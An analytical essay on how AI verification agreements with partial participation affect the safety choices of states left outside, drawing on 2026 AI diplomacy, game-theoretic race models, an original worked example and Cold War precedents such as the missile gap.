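# Partial participation in international verification agreements and the incentives of rival states

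## Verification agreements and the states that stay outside them

Suppose three states are building advanced AI. A and B agree to cap the size of their largest training runs (the computations that produce a new model), and they open their data centres to each other's inspectors. C refuses to join. Each government must still decide how much testing and security work to do before it uses a new system, and each knows that another state may pull ahead during that work. Does the agreement between A and B change what C decides? And can A and B safely keep to it while C continues its programme?

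The pact between A and B is a verification agreement, which lets each party check, by inspection or other agreed means, whether the others comply. A and B are its members, and C is an outsider. Participation is partial when an agreement is in force and at least one state able to develop the restricted technology is an outsider. Partial participation has been a problem in nuclear and other arms control for decades. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, the problem is still hypothetical because no verified agreement limits AI development as of early December 2026.

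### What verification does

Members first declare what they have, which for AI might mean data centres, stocks of specialised chips and large training runs. Inspectors or instruments then compare the declarations with what is on the ground and look for anything undeclared. Verification must also detect violations early enough for the other members to respond. A breakout is a secret or sudden advance by a state that had agreed to hold back, and the response window is the time in which a complying state can still answer a breakout before it loses its position. In a hypothetical case, if a cheating state needs eight months to turn a hidden data centre into a lead that nobody can close, and inspectors tend to find hidden data centres after ten, they would usually discover the violation two months after the response window had closed.

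States accept verification because they cannot reach some agreements without it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If neither state can see what the other is doing, neither can put much trust in a promise of restraint. Verification lets each state make its own restraint depend on the other's. The paper's historical example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which the United States and the Soviet Union concluded after new ways of verifying missiles had made more agreements feasible.

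Harack and colleagues also distinguish unilateral from cooperative verification. Unilateral methods, such as satellites and spying, work without the consent of the state being watched, while cooperative methods need that state to help demonstrate its own compliance. Unilateral methods can show the broad shape of an AI programme, such as investment in chips and power supply, but outsiders cannot reliably learn what computations a state is running. Harack and colleagues therefore put most of their hopes in cooperative schemes built around the chips, which are physical objects and so easier to control than data or algorithms. These schemes would not cover C, which is outside the agreement, so A and B could learn about each other's programmes in some detail while still guessing at C's.

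Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Under one scheme, states would install purpose-built verification hardware in their data centres and use a further data centre, verified by both sides, to run checks without exposing secrets. The assumptions behind this judgement are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can spread training over many small sites and that better algorithms may quickly raise what a given stock of chips can do. That makes the conclusion more robust than most forecasts of its kind, though it assumes that governments make the effort. Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about verification for AI-enabled weapons, rating the prospects "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same five years.

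One obstacle to verification agreements is the transparency-security trade-off, the belief that the openness needed to prove compliance makes a state less secure. A rival outside the agreement presumably makes this concern worse. If state A admits inspectors from state B, it has to worry about what B learns and what might leak from B to state C, the outside rival.

### Safety against speed

C, like A and B, faces a safety-performance trade-off between effort that lowers the risk of disaster and effort that raises its chance of winning the race. For example, the same engineers can look for dangerous behaviour in a finished model or train its successor. Not all safety work slows development, since a system that reliably does what its operators want is also a better product. But where safety and speed do compete, states have an incentive to favour speed, because a state that neglects safety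 keeps most of the benefit of finishing first, while the damage from an accident may fall on everybody.

Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) quotes the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, describing a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want to promote responsible use of AI but also fear falling behind their rivals. His remark shows how one government sees its position, but it doesn't measure how much safety anyone has given up. In formal models of the AI race, that amount depends heavily on what the racers know about one another.

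### Who is outside

The effect of a state staying outside an agreement depends largely on which state it is. The hardest case is a leading rival staying out, as when the United States and its allies submit to inspection and China does not, or the reverse. Because the outsider could plausibly win the competition, members must fear that their own restraint helps it, and domestic opponents of the agreement will be quick to say so.

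Partial participation seems easier to manage when the leading states join and only less advanced states stay out. If the United States and China limited themselves under mutual inspection, a country several years behind would close the gap gradually, and the members could use that time to bring it into the agreement or revise their terms. It is uncertain how much time they would have. If algorithms improve as fast as Harack and colleagues consider possible, a state with modest data centres may be closer to the frontier than its chip count suggests. Companies might also move work to a country without inspections.

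In the reverse arrangement, the lesser states join and the leaders stay outside. Inspections among the members, however thorough, do not slow the race between the leaders. The members may still have some leverage, because a state that develops little AI itself can be a major supplier to those that do. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* (2026), an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, notes that Japan supplies vital chipmaking equipment and that South Korea dominates advanced memory. It is unclear whether suppliers would use such a position to press for inspection.

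### How an agreement can affect an outsider

An agreement does not legally bind a state that never joined, but it can still influence that state's behaviour by changing what the state knows, what it gains by racing, or what it loses by joining or refusing.

Inspection produces facts about the programmes of A and B, and some of those facts will reach C because the members publish them or somebody leaks them. This information does not by itself make C more cautious. C might slow down if it learns that A is further behind than it had feared, but it might equally speed up if it learns that A is level with it.

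If A and B actually slow down, C can take the lead with less effort, which gives it a reason to push harder. But C also faces less pressure from rivals behind it, so it has more room for testing and a reason to be careful. Which incentive is stronger depends on factors such as the size of the gap and how much C fears losing.

The members have their most direct control over what C loses by joining or refusing. If C joins, it must admit inspectors and give up some options, but if it refuses, it can lose access to chips, markets or benefits reserved for members. The threat of a penalty gives C a reason to join only if joining would avoid it. An export ban that C would face even after accepting inspection may slow its programme, but it gives C no reason to accept.

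### AI diplomacy in 2026

Governments produced several texts and understandings on AI during 2026. None of them is a verification agreement, and none requires a state to declare its AI programme to a rival or open it to inspection. But the membership patterns described above also appear in them, which gives some idea of which states are willing to negotiate with each other.

The leading states stayed outside the declaration issued in February 2026 at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in A Coruña, Spain. Of the 85 states attending, 35 signed at the time, by Capacity's count. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, put the number at 40 on 26 February, and the undated list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45. The United States and China are not among them.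 Both had endorsed the first summit's text in 2023, and of the two, only the United States endorsed the second in 2024. As RSIS observed, this was the first REAIM document that neither endorsed.

The REAIM (2026) declaration would have required little of the states that stayed outside it. The endorsing states invite one another to take confidence-building measures "on a voluntary basis" and to share information on their policies "where consistent with national security". They also mention exploring visits to facilities, again subject to national security. These visits are the closest the document comes to inspection, and a host could decline any it did not want.

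The United States and China have dealt with each other directly, without other states. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that their September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments did announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official versions, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese one uses "AI".

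An analysis in the American defence publication War on the Rocks (2026) classes these arrangements as confidence-building measures because they have no means of verification or enforcement. Such measures are voluntary steps by which rivals try to reduce opacity and avoid accidental escalation. They can be useful. The United States used its 1963 hotline to Moscow to prevent miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. Such measures are also easy to drop, as Russia showed in 2023 when it stopped sharing information on its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European transparency arrangement. A government learns from an incident channel only what its rival chooses to report. The AI channel was not yet working in mid-November, and senior officials were still relying largely on direct contact, according to a Reuters report carried by the American broadcaster VOA (2026).

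Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure "that AI remains under human control". Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work in practice. Neither has published a means of checking it, and one would be hard to devise, because Harack and colleagues found verification least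 promising for the behaviour of AI in weapons. Bessent did not present the understanding as slowing the race for AI supremacy. He said that this competition would not affect it, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

The leading rival state is also outside the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners (Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom) signed on 15 November. *Secure Foundations* (Tulsa Today, 2026) reprints the full text. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI. The ten states agree to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from theft, illicit transfer and hostile control, and to set up working groups. The declaration does not require them to limit their own AI development or open it to inspection.

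Such a grouping influences an outsider, if at all, by changing what it loses by staying out. But the signatories offered Beijing no terms for joining, and on 16 November the US Commerce Department separately tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to a question about the declaration by saying that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings, VOA reported. China has its own grouping, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July with 29 members and soon had 37, according to The Standard. Some countries deal with both sides. Kazakhstan belongs to both groupings, and Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with Beijing within days of signing the American declaration.

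Formal arms control has not advanced alongside these contacts. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen promising dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no arms-control talks. China has consistently rejected three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A state that believes itself behind in AI could object to a cap for the same reason. At the start of December, Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), and their armed forces were making slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents.

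## How knowledge of a rival's capability changes safety choices

News about a rival's capability can make a state more or less careful, depending mainly on how close the two are in capability and how much a small lead is worth. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models this choice using game theory. It compares rivals who can see each other's capabilities with rivals who can't. The model doesn't include inspectors or an agreement, but inspection is one way to make capabilities visible.

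### Two states and one race

Two states compete to build a valuable but dangerous technology, such as a powerful AI system. Each state starts with a capability x, which stands for things it can't change quickly, such as its wealth. x is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. Each state then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is x − s. For example, a state with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.5 has a performance of 0.7, and it could raise that to 0.9 by cutting safety to 0.3.

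Better performance makes winning more likely without guaranteeing it. Writing k for performance, the chance that state i beats state j is:

P(i wins) = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

The number m measures the race's decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, each side is equally likely to win. A performance lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time at m = 1, 62 per cent at m = 5 and 88 per cent at m = 20, and this approaches 100 per cent as m grows without limit. Low values suit early research, where luck matters a lot, and high values suit a technology whose remaining steps are well understood.

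The winner puts the technology to use. This succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally. A state values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's success at 1 − η. Here η is enmity, or how much a state loses when its rival, rather than itself, succeeds safely. At η = 0.9, a rival's safe success is worth only 0.1, which is not much better than a disaster. State i's expected payoff is therefore:

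E[uᵢ] = sᵢ · P(i wins) + (1 − η) · sⱼ · P(j wins)

The state's expected payoff is the chance that it wins and succeeds, plus the chance that its rival wins and succeeds, with the rival's success discounted for enmity.

Suppose two equally capable states both choose a safety level of 0.8, with η = 0.9. Each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.44. If one state cut its safety to 0.7, its expected payoff at m = 20 would rise to 0.63, because it would win 88 per cent of the time. At m = 1 its expected payoff would fall to 0.41, because the danger would increase while its chance of winning barely improved. The other state has the same incentives, so the model's solution is an equilibrium, a pair of safety levels that neither state would want to change on its own.

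### What the states know

Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the game under three conditions. With no information, neither state knows even its own capability. With private information, each state knows its own capability but not its rival's. With public information, both states know both capabilities.

Having no information about capabilities is never riskier than having private information, where each state knows only its own capability. A state that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether it needs to cut corners, and it has an even chance of being the stronger one. Once states learn their own capabilities, the weak ones take risks to make up for their weakness. But policy can hardly rely on ignorance, since governments usually have some idea of what they can build. The useful comparison for inspection is therefore between private information and public information, where states also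 know their rivals' capabilities.

That comparison is easiest to follow in the limit where the better performer always wins. With public information, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1, and the laggard's is (1 − η) times the leader's. At η = 0.9, a gap of 0.1 gives the leader a safety level of 0.11, which means an 89 per cent chance of disaster. A gap of 0.45 raises the leader's safety level to 0.50, and a leader that is at least 0.9 ahead takes no risk.

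Suppose that a leader with a gap of 0.1 tried to be more careful and chose a safety level of 0.5. The laggard could overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.4. It would then win the race and expect a payoff of almost 0.4, compared with only 0.05 if it let the leader win. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level, s, until the laggard no longer gains by overtaking. Overtaking gives the laggard at most s minus the gap, and losing gives it (1 − η) · s. These are equal when s is the gap divided by η.

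With private information, a state can't adjust to a particular rival. In the same limit, it chooses a safety level of x / (1 + η), based only on its own capability. The table applies both formulas to three pairs of states at η = 0.9.

| Capabilities of the two states | Winner's safety, private information | Winner's safety, public information |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 and 1.2 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| 1.3 and 0.4 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
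| 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

Openness is very bad for the two strong states in the first row. Each would have been fairly careful on the assumption that its rival was probably weaker, but now learns that the other is just behind or just ahead. In the second row, the strong state learns that it has time to be safe, and the weak one learns that it can't win by taking large risks. In the third row, both states are weak and would have taken large risks if they hadn't known each other's capability. The leader can be slightly more cautious once it sees that its rival is even weaker.

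### When openness becomes the riskier condition

Real races involve luck, and luck makes openness safer for close rivals. For two equally capable states under public information, the payoff formula implies an equilibrium safety level of 2 / (m · η), again capped at 1. With η = 0.9, this level rises from 0.11 at m = 20 to 0.44 at m = 5, and at about m = 2 both states choose full safety. When luck matters more, cutting safety gives a state little advantage, so neither has to match the other's cuts.

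Making a race less decisive raises safety more when states know each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated a race in which one state's capability stayed at 0.5 while the other's varied. When they reduced decisiveness from the limit to m = 5, the winner's expected safety rose quickly under public information, even when the states were equally capable, but much less under private information. Openness therefore looks worst in highly decisive races.

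The paper's main figure plots the overall risk of disaster against m, with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9. Public information is safer than private information up to about m = 6 and riskier above that. At m = 6, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time, so public information can become riskier while the outcome of the race is still far from certain. However, the threshold of 6 depends on the chosen μ and η, and it doesn't translate directly into units that a government could measure.

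The disadvantage of openness doesn't keep growing as races become more decisive. In simulations from an August 2023 working version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the risk under public information rises sharply at first with decisiveness (m), but falls slightly once m passes 20. The paper marks the two conditions as equally risky in the limit, so for these parameters openness is worse in fairly decisive races but makes no difference in perfectly decisive ones.

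Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states should favour openness in early research or unfamiliar fields, and that secrecy is safer in the final stages of a race. Applying this to AI requires judging how decisive the AI race is. They concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and suggest inferring what states believe about it from how confidently those states predict progress. This is a rough guide, since a government can be confident and wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress may increase the danger by persuading states that cutting corners will win the race.

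### The earlier model, without luck

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already studied the case in which the best performer always wins. Their set-up was much the same, except that it had teams developing AI instead of states and allowed any number of teams. They concluded that danger tends to increase as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, which they called an information hazard, meaning harm that comes from true knowledge. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to the no-information condition, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to develop or which approaches would lead to it.

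Emery-Xu and colleagues made this general warning about information conditional by adding luck, but even without luck, either private or public information could carry the higher risk. With two teams and an enmity of 0.9, the 2013 formulas give a disaster risk of 0.65 under private information and 0.63 under public information when μ = 1. When μ = 3, the risks are 0.13 and 0.27. A larger μ means that teams differ more in capability, so a given cut in safety is less likely to change who wins. Risk therefore falls in both conditions, but it falls more under private information. This is because a reckless winner under private information has to be weak, which requires both teams to be weak, while under public information the teams only have to be close in capability, which remains fairly common even when capabilities vary widely.

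Armstrong and colleagues also find that public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low. They suggest encouraging sharing in such races and keeping knowledge private where capability or enmity is high. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and so harder for teams to reach the agreements they may need. This is a serious qualification for a verification agreement, because hiding capabilities might make a given race safer while removing the evidence that states need to end it.

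Adding competitors usually raises the risk. At μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, going from two teams to five raises it from 0.20 to 0.68 with no information and from 0.49 to 0.73 with public information. With private information and a high enough μ, however, extra teams can reduce the risk because they make a weak winner less likely.

### Enmity and careless rivals

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that higher enmity never makes states safer, whatever they know about each other's capabilities. In highly decisive races, where a small lead settles the outcome, the risk can reach its maximum while enmity is still low, so even rivals on fairly good terms might race dangerously.

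In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Real programmes run risky tests before anyone has won, so Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's safety level count. Each state then suffers less of the harm from its own carelessness and relies partly on the other's caution, so both are less careful. If the winner's and loser's choices count equally, each state's safety level falls from 0.80 to 0.44 (with no information, μ = 1.44, η = 0.9 and no luck in the race).

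States may also differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster. In the model, a state that cares less takes more risks, and its rival responds by cutting its own safety too. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may care less than democracies, because democracies tend to take more care to avoid military casualties. That is thin evidence for how states would behave in a technology race, but the rival's response in the model doesn't depend on regime type.

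### The missile gap

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races. Their example of a large apparent gap under private information is the missile gap of the late 1950s, when the United States believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet missiles as early as 1959. The United States therefore built quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, on the paper's figures. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing its real capabilities.

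Good evidence supports the claim about mistaken beliefs. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study by Bird and Bird published by the CIA, concludes that the real missile gap favoured the United States, and it names Soviet secrecy and deceptive announcements among the causes of the mistaken belief. In September 1961 American intelligence agencies sharply reduced their estimate of Soviet ICBM strength, in a document reproduced in the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. The fuller text from the State Department gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers and notes that Soviet propaganda had created an image of much greater strength.

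But US agencies disagreed about the size of the Soviet force, and the model doesn't account for disagreement within a government. Air Force intelligence dissented from the 1961 estimate and put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers. In an earlier assessment, the US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, all the agencies on the US Intelligence Board had thought it unlikely that the Soviets would have more than 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. The Air Force's expectation of hundreds by 1959 was therefore an extreme view.

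The timing is a bigger problem because, on the paper's own figures, most of the American build-up came after 1961, when the United States already knew it was ahead. If fear of being behind had been the main cause, better information should have slowed the programme. Some of the later growth may reflect decisions Washington had already taken, and the 1961 estimate did predict 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. Bird and Bird say that this estimate allowed a "rationalization" of defence procurement in 1962 and 1963, so it had some effect, but it didn't prevent a very large build-up.

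It is also unclear whether the alarm came from secrecy. A CIA history (1975) traces the controversy to an intelligence estimate prompted by the announced Soviet ICBM test of August 1957 and the first two Sputnik satellites. According to Bird and Bird, these apparent successes led the United States to start or accelerate about a dozen strategic attack programmes. So American officials were reacting to a mixture of real public demonstrations, false claims and missing information, whereas the model's private condition contains no signals from the rival. The case can also support different explanations. In the August 2023 working version, Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote that Soviet leaders proceeded slowly because they knew they were ahead. The published paper drops this explanation and says that Soviet leaders exaggerated their strength in the hope that the United States would give up.

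### Sputnik and the atomic bomb

The paper uses Sputnik as its example of close rivals under public information. The United States had given its own satellite project low priority. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, the United States sped up and reached orbit four months later. According to the paper, President Eisenhower's government had underestimated Soviet progress, and the launch revealed that the race was close.

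Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (2017), an article in the CIA's journal, disputes the idea that the launch surprised the government. According to the article, the administration knew of the Soviet plans and expected a satellite in orbit by the end of 1957 at the latest. The CIA has an interest in saying so. In Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017), the intelligence historian Vince Houghton was somewhat sceptical, noting that such documents sometimes serve to protect an agency's reputation. But he thought Eisenhower understood why the Soviet Union had got there first and may have overlooked how the public would react. If so, the launch changed American policy mainly through public pressure. It would still show that openness can intensify a race, but through a mechanism the model doesn't contain.

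The model predicts how much safety states give up, but the missile and satellite cases are also limited because they show only that states spent more or moved faster. A US satellite launch failed in December 1957, but the paper doesn't establish that haste caused the failure. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the space race probably carried less overall risk than many other technology races.

The paper's account of the atomic bomb comes closer to testing the prediction. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and American and British officials were much more confident that a bomb would work. The United States then greatly increased its spending, and later went ahead with the Trinity test although the physicist Edward Teller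 and others still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which their calculations had shown to be improbable. This fits the prediction that states take more risks as a race becomes more decisive. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one, which suggests that ignorance of a rival's weakness mattered too. But the paper also notes that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, so information about the rival apparently did not make the project safer when it should have.

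### What the model leaves out

The model covers two states in one race, and neither can stay out. Each chooses its safety level once, and its capability stays fixed until one of them wins, so a laggard can't catch up while the leader pauses for tests. Both know how decisive the race is and how much each unit of safety slows a state down. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge these assumptions. They point out that the atomic race became more decisive as it went on, and that a state may cut corners simply because it believes its rival thinks the race is decisive.

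The finding that close races are more dangerous may depend on some of these simplifications. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, follows a leader and a laggard over time. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise it, a larger performance gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Showing a hostile laggard that it is far behind might therefore not calm it.

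Information in the model is also symmetrical, so either both states learn about each other or neither does. But inspection among members could reveal their capabilities to an outsider that discloses nothing in return. The model also has no treaty, so a state can't promise restraint in exchange for its rival's and can use what it learns only to decide how hard to race. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, presents a related model in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. They find that such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing and reduce the risk.

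## What an outsider learns when only its rivals are inspected

When A and B admit inspectors and C doesn't, C may learn a good deal about A and B while they learn nothing new about C. Emery-Xu and colleagues don't solve this one-sided case, so neither their private nor their public result carries over directly to an agreement with an outsider. In the August 2023 working version, they leave voluntary disclosure and spying to later work.

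### What inspectors disclose, and to whom

Inspection can reveal a member's capability, such as its chips, power supply and researchers. It can also reveal the member's current restraint, meaning how far below that capability it is working, or its safety practice, such as how long it tests a system before using it. An agreement can disclose one of these without the others. If inspectors certify that member A's largest training run stayed under a cap, they disclose A's restraint but not how fast A could move if it dropped the cap. An inventory of A's chips gives an indication of how fast it could move but reveals little about its restraint.

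The most useful thing for C to learn about a member is its performance (capability minus safety), because that is what C has to beat. Safety practice also matters to C, because C has to live with the result if A wins. At an enmity of 0.9, a safe success by A is worth only 0.1 to C, so learning that A is careful hardly affects C's choice. At an enmity of 0.3, it would be worth 0.7, and C would have a much better reason to let a careful A finish first.

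Even if members try to keep the findings to themselves, C can usually read the treaty, and it can infer the most that the members are doing from a public cap and a public finding of compliance. It may learn the rest by spying. Emery-Xu and colleagues note in the working version that Soviet spying probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. Those spies mostly obtained know-how, which suggests that records proving compliance may also help a reader build the technology.

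Whether the race is over stockpiles or a new technology also matters. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Competitive Model of Arms Accumulation* presents a model in which East and West add to their stocks of weapons over time. Both end up with fewer weapons when each can monitor the other's stock. That is encouraging for inspection in general, but in the model both sides can monitor each other and respond to a build-up as it happens. In a race for a new technology, one side may succeed before the other responds.

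### An example with one visible member

The calculation below is an original illustration, not a published result. It keeps Emery-Xu and colleagues' payoffs and the limiting case in which the better performer always wins, but makes only one state visible.

The member has capability x. The outsider's capability, y, which the member can't see, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 (so μ = 1), and enmity is 0.9. The member moves first and chooses a safety level s, which fixes its performance at x − s, and inspectors publish both numbers. The outsider then has two sensible options. It can win with the highest safety level that still beats the member, which is just under y − (x − s), or let the member win and receive 0.1 × s. Winning is better for the outsider whenever y is above x − 0.9s.

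The member therefore wins with probability x − 0.9s, and its expected payoff is:

E[u] = s · (x − 0.9s) + 0.05 · [(1 − x + s)² − 0.01s²]

The first term comes from the member's own safe success. The second is a tenth of the outsider's safe success, averaged over the cases in which the outsider chooses to win. For the members considered here, the payoff is highest at s = (0.1 + 0.9x) / 1.701. A member of capability 0.5 chooses a safety level of about 0.32, and one of capability 0.9 chooses about 0.53.

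| What the states can see | Winner's expected safety, member at 0.5 | Member's chance of winning | Winner's expected safety, member at 0.9 | Member's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other | 0.33 | 50% | 0.48 | 90% |
| Each sees the other | 0.28 | 50% | 0.46 | 90% |
| The outsider sees the member | 0.41 | 21% | 0.42 | 42% |

When the member's capability is 0.5, the race is safest if only the member is visible to its rival, rather than both sides or neither. An outsider of capability 0.9 can see that the member's performance is only about 0.18, so it can choose a safety level of 0.72 and still win. If it knew nothing about the member, it would choose 0.47 in case its rival was strong. If each could see the other, the member would cut its own safety to stay in contention, and the outsider could go no higher than 0.44.

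The effect reverses when the member's capability passes about 0.72, and at 0.9 one-sided visibility gives the most dangerous race. If neither state could see the other, an outsider of capability 0.6 would lose to a member with a safety level of 0.47. Once the outsider can see the member, it knows it can win with a safety level of about 0.23, and it does so because losing would give it only 0.05. The member is more careful than before, but it wins less than half as often, and the outsiders that beat it have an average safety level of only 0.34.

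In both cases, the outsider can see the member's restraint and judge how cautious it can be and still win. A strong outsider facing a middling member can be very cautious. A weaker outsider facing a strong member learns that it can win after all, but only by taking large risks.

Suppose a treaty binds the member of capability 0.5 to a safety level of 0.5. The member's performance falls to zero, so the outsider can put almost all its capability into safety and still win. The winner's expected safety rises to 0.52, but the member wins only 5 per cent of the time. Under the treaty, the member's expected payoff is 0.07 and the outsider's is 0.50. When the member is visible but free to choose its safety level, the payoffs are 0.10 and 0.35, and when neither state can see the other, they are 0.15 and 0.21. The treaty makes a disaster less likely, but the outsider gets most of the benefit. A government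 that mainly feared an accident might accept this, but at an enmity of 0.9 the member would rather not be visible at all.

These figures depend as much on timing as on inspection. The member commits itself and can't respond, whereas a real member might speed up again after the inspectors had left, so a real outsider would probably keep some margin. Luck would also matter, because an outsider only just ahead would win about half the time. The results can also change abruptly. A member weaker than about 0.45 would do best to stop competing, choose full safety and let the outsider win carefully, which would raise the winner's expected safety to about 0.9 or higher. The exact figures therefore matter less than the reasons behind them.

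### Why states arm in private

States also hide their capabilities to get better terms in disputes. Emery-Xu and colleagues credit Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* with showing that states thought to be relatively weak tend to arm in private to secure a better bargain.

In Kydd's summary of his model, arms races arise when two states have a conflict of interest and at least one may be unable to bear the strain of higher military spending. A rich state and a poor one may make the same demand, but if a sceptical rival refuses, only the rich state arms heavily enough to insist. The race shows whether the state was bluffing, so it can reduce uncertainty and possibly the risk of war. Kydd concludes that arms control agreements are hardest to reach when they are most needed, in disputes where uncertainty could lead to war.

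In the other model, by Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), the states create the uncertainty themselves. Two states start with no secrets, decide how much to arm, and then bargain. Each has an incentive to keep the other unsure of its exact strength, even though this uncertainty can lead to war. Roughly, this is because weapons are expensive and go unused if the states settle peacefully. If a rival were sure that a state had armed to a certain level and always settled on that basis, the state could save money by not arming and still get the same settlement, so the rival would be wrong to be sure. An outsider might therefore refuse inspection even if it had nothing to hide when the members asked, because it would want to keep its later choices about arming unpredictable.

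A technology race adds another reason for secrecy, since merely showing that something is possible can attract competitors. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme in closed cities that were left off most maps and that even Soviet citizens were barred from entering. But states also show their strength when they think doing so will discourage a rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues give as examples the hydrogen bomb tests by the United States in 1952 and the Soviet Union in 1953.

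### What members can infer from a refusal

Secrecy is harder to excuse when a state could prove its capabilities with little sacrifice, as it often can. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, points out that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to do this credibly. In 1887, during difficult negotiations with Russia, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria. If C could settle the members' doubts that easily, its silence would need an explanation.

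The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out the general argument in 1981, for cases such as a seller who knows the quality of his goods and can prove it. Suppose buyers assume that a silent seller's goods are of average quality. The seller with the best goods gains by proving their quality. This lowers the average among those who stay silent, so the next-best seller gains by proving his too, and so on, until buyers assume that anybody still silent has the worst goods. Economists call this unravelling. If it applied to inspection, members would assume that C was hiding whatever it least wanted them to know.

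An outsider that keeps its capability secret need not have a strong programme. Suppose the outsider could prove its capability before the member of capability 0.5 chose a safety level. An outsider of capability 0.8 would do so. The member would see that it couldn't win and would have no reason to hurry, so the outsider could win at full safety, raising its payoff from 0.62 to 1. An outsider of capability 0.3 would prefer to stay silent, because the member would adjust its safety level to stay just out of the outsider's reach, and the outsider's payoff would fall from 0.12 to 0.02. In this example, silence is a sign of weakness. Members who took it as a sign of strength and sped up would be repeating the United States' mistake over the missile gap.

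Baliga and Sjöström's *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008) shows that unravelling can also fail altogether, even when inspections cost very little and are always accurate. In their game, a small power may try to acquire advanced weapons, and then decides whether to admit inspectors. A big power, which may or may not gain from a war, decides whether to attack. Only the small power knows whether it is a "crazy" type that might, for example, share its weapons with terrorists, and inspectors cannot check this.

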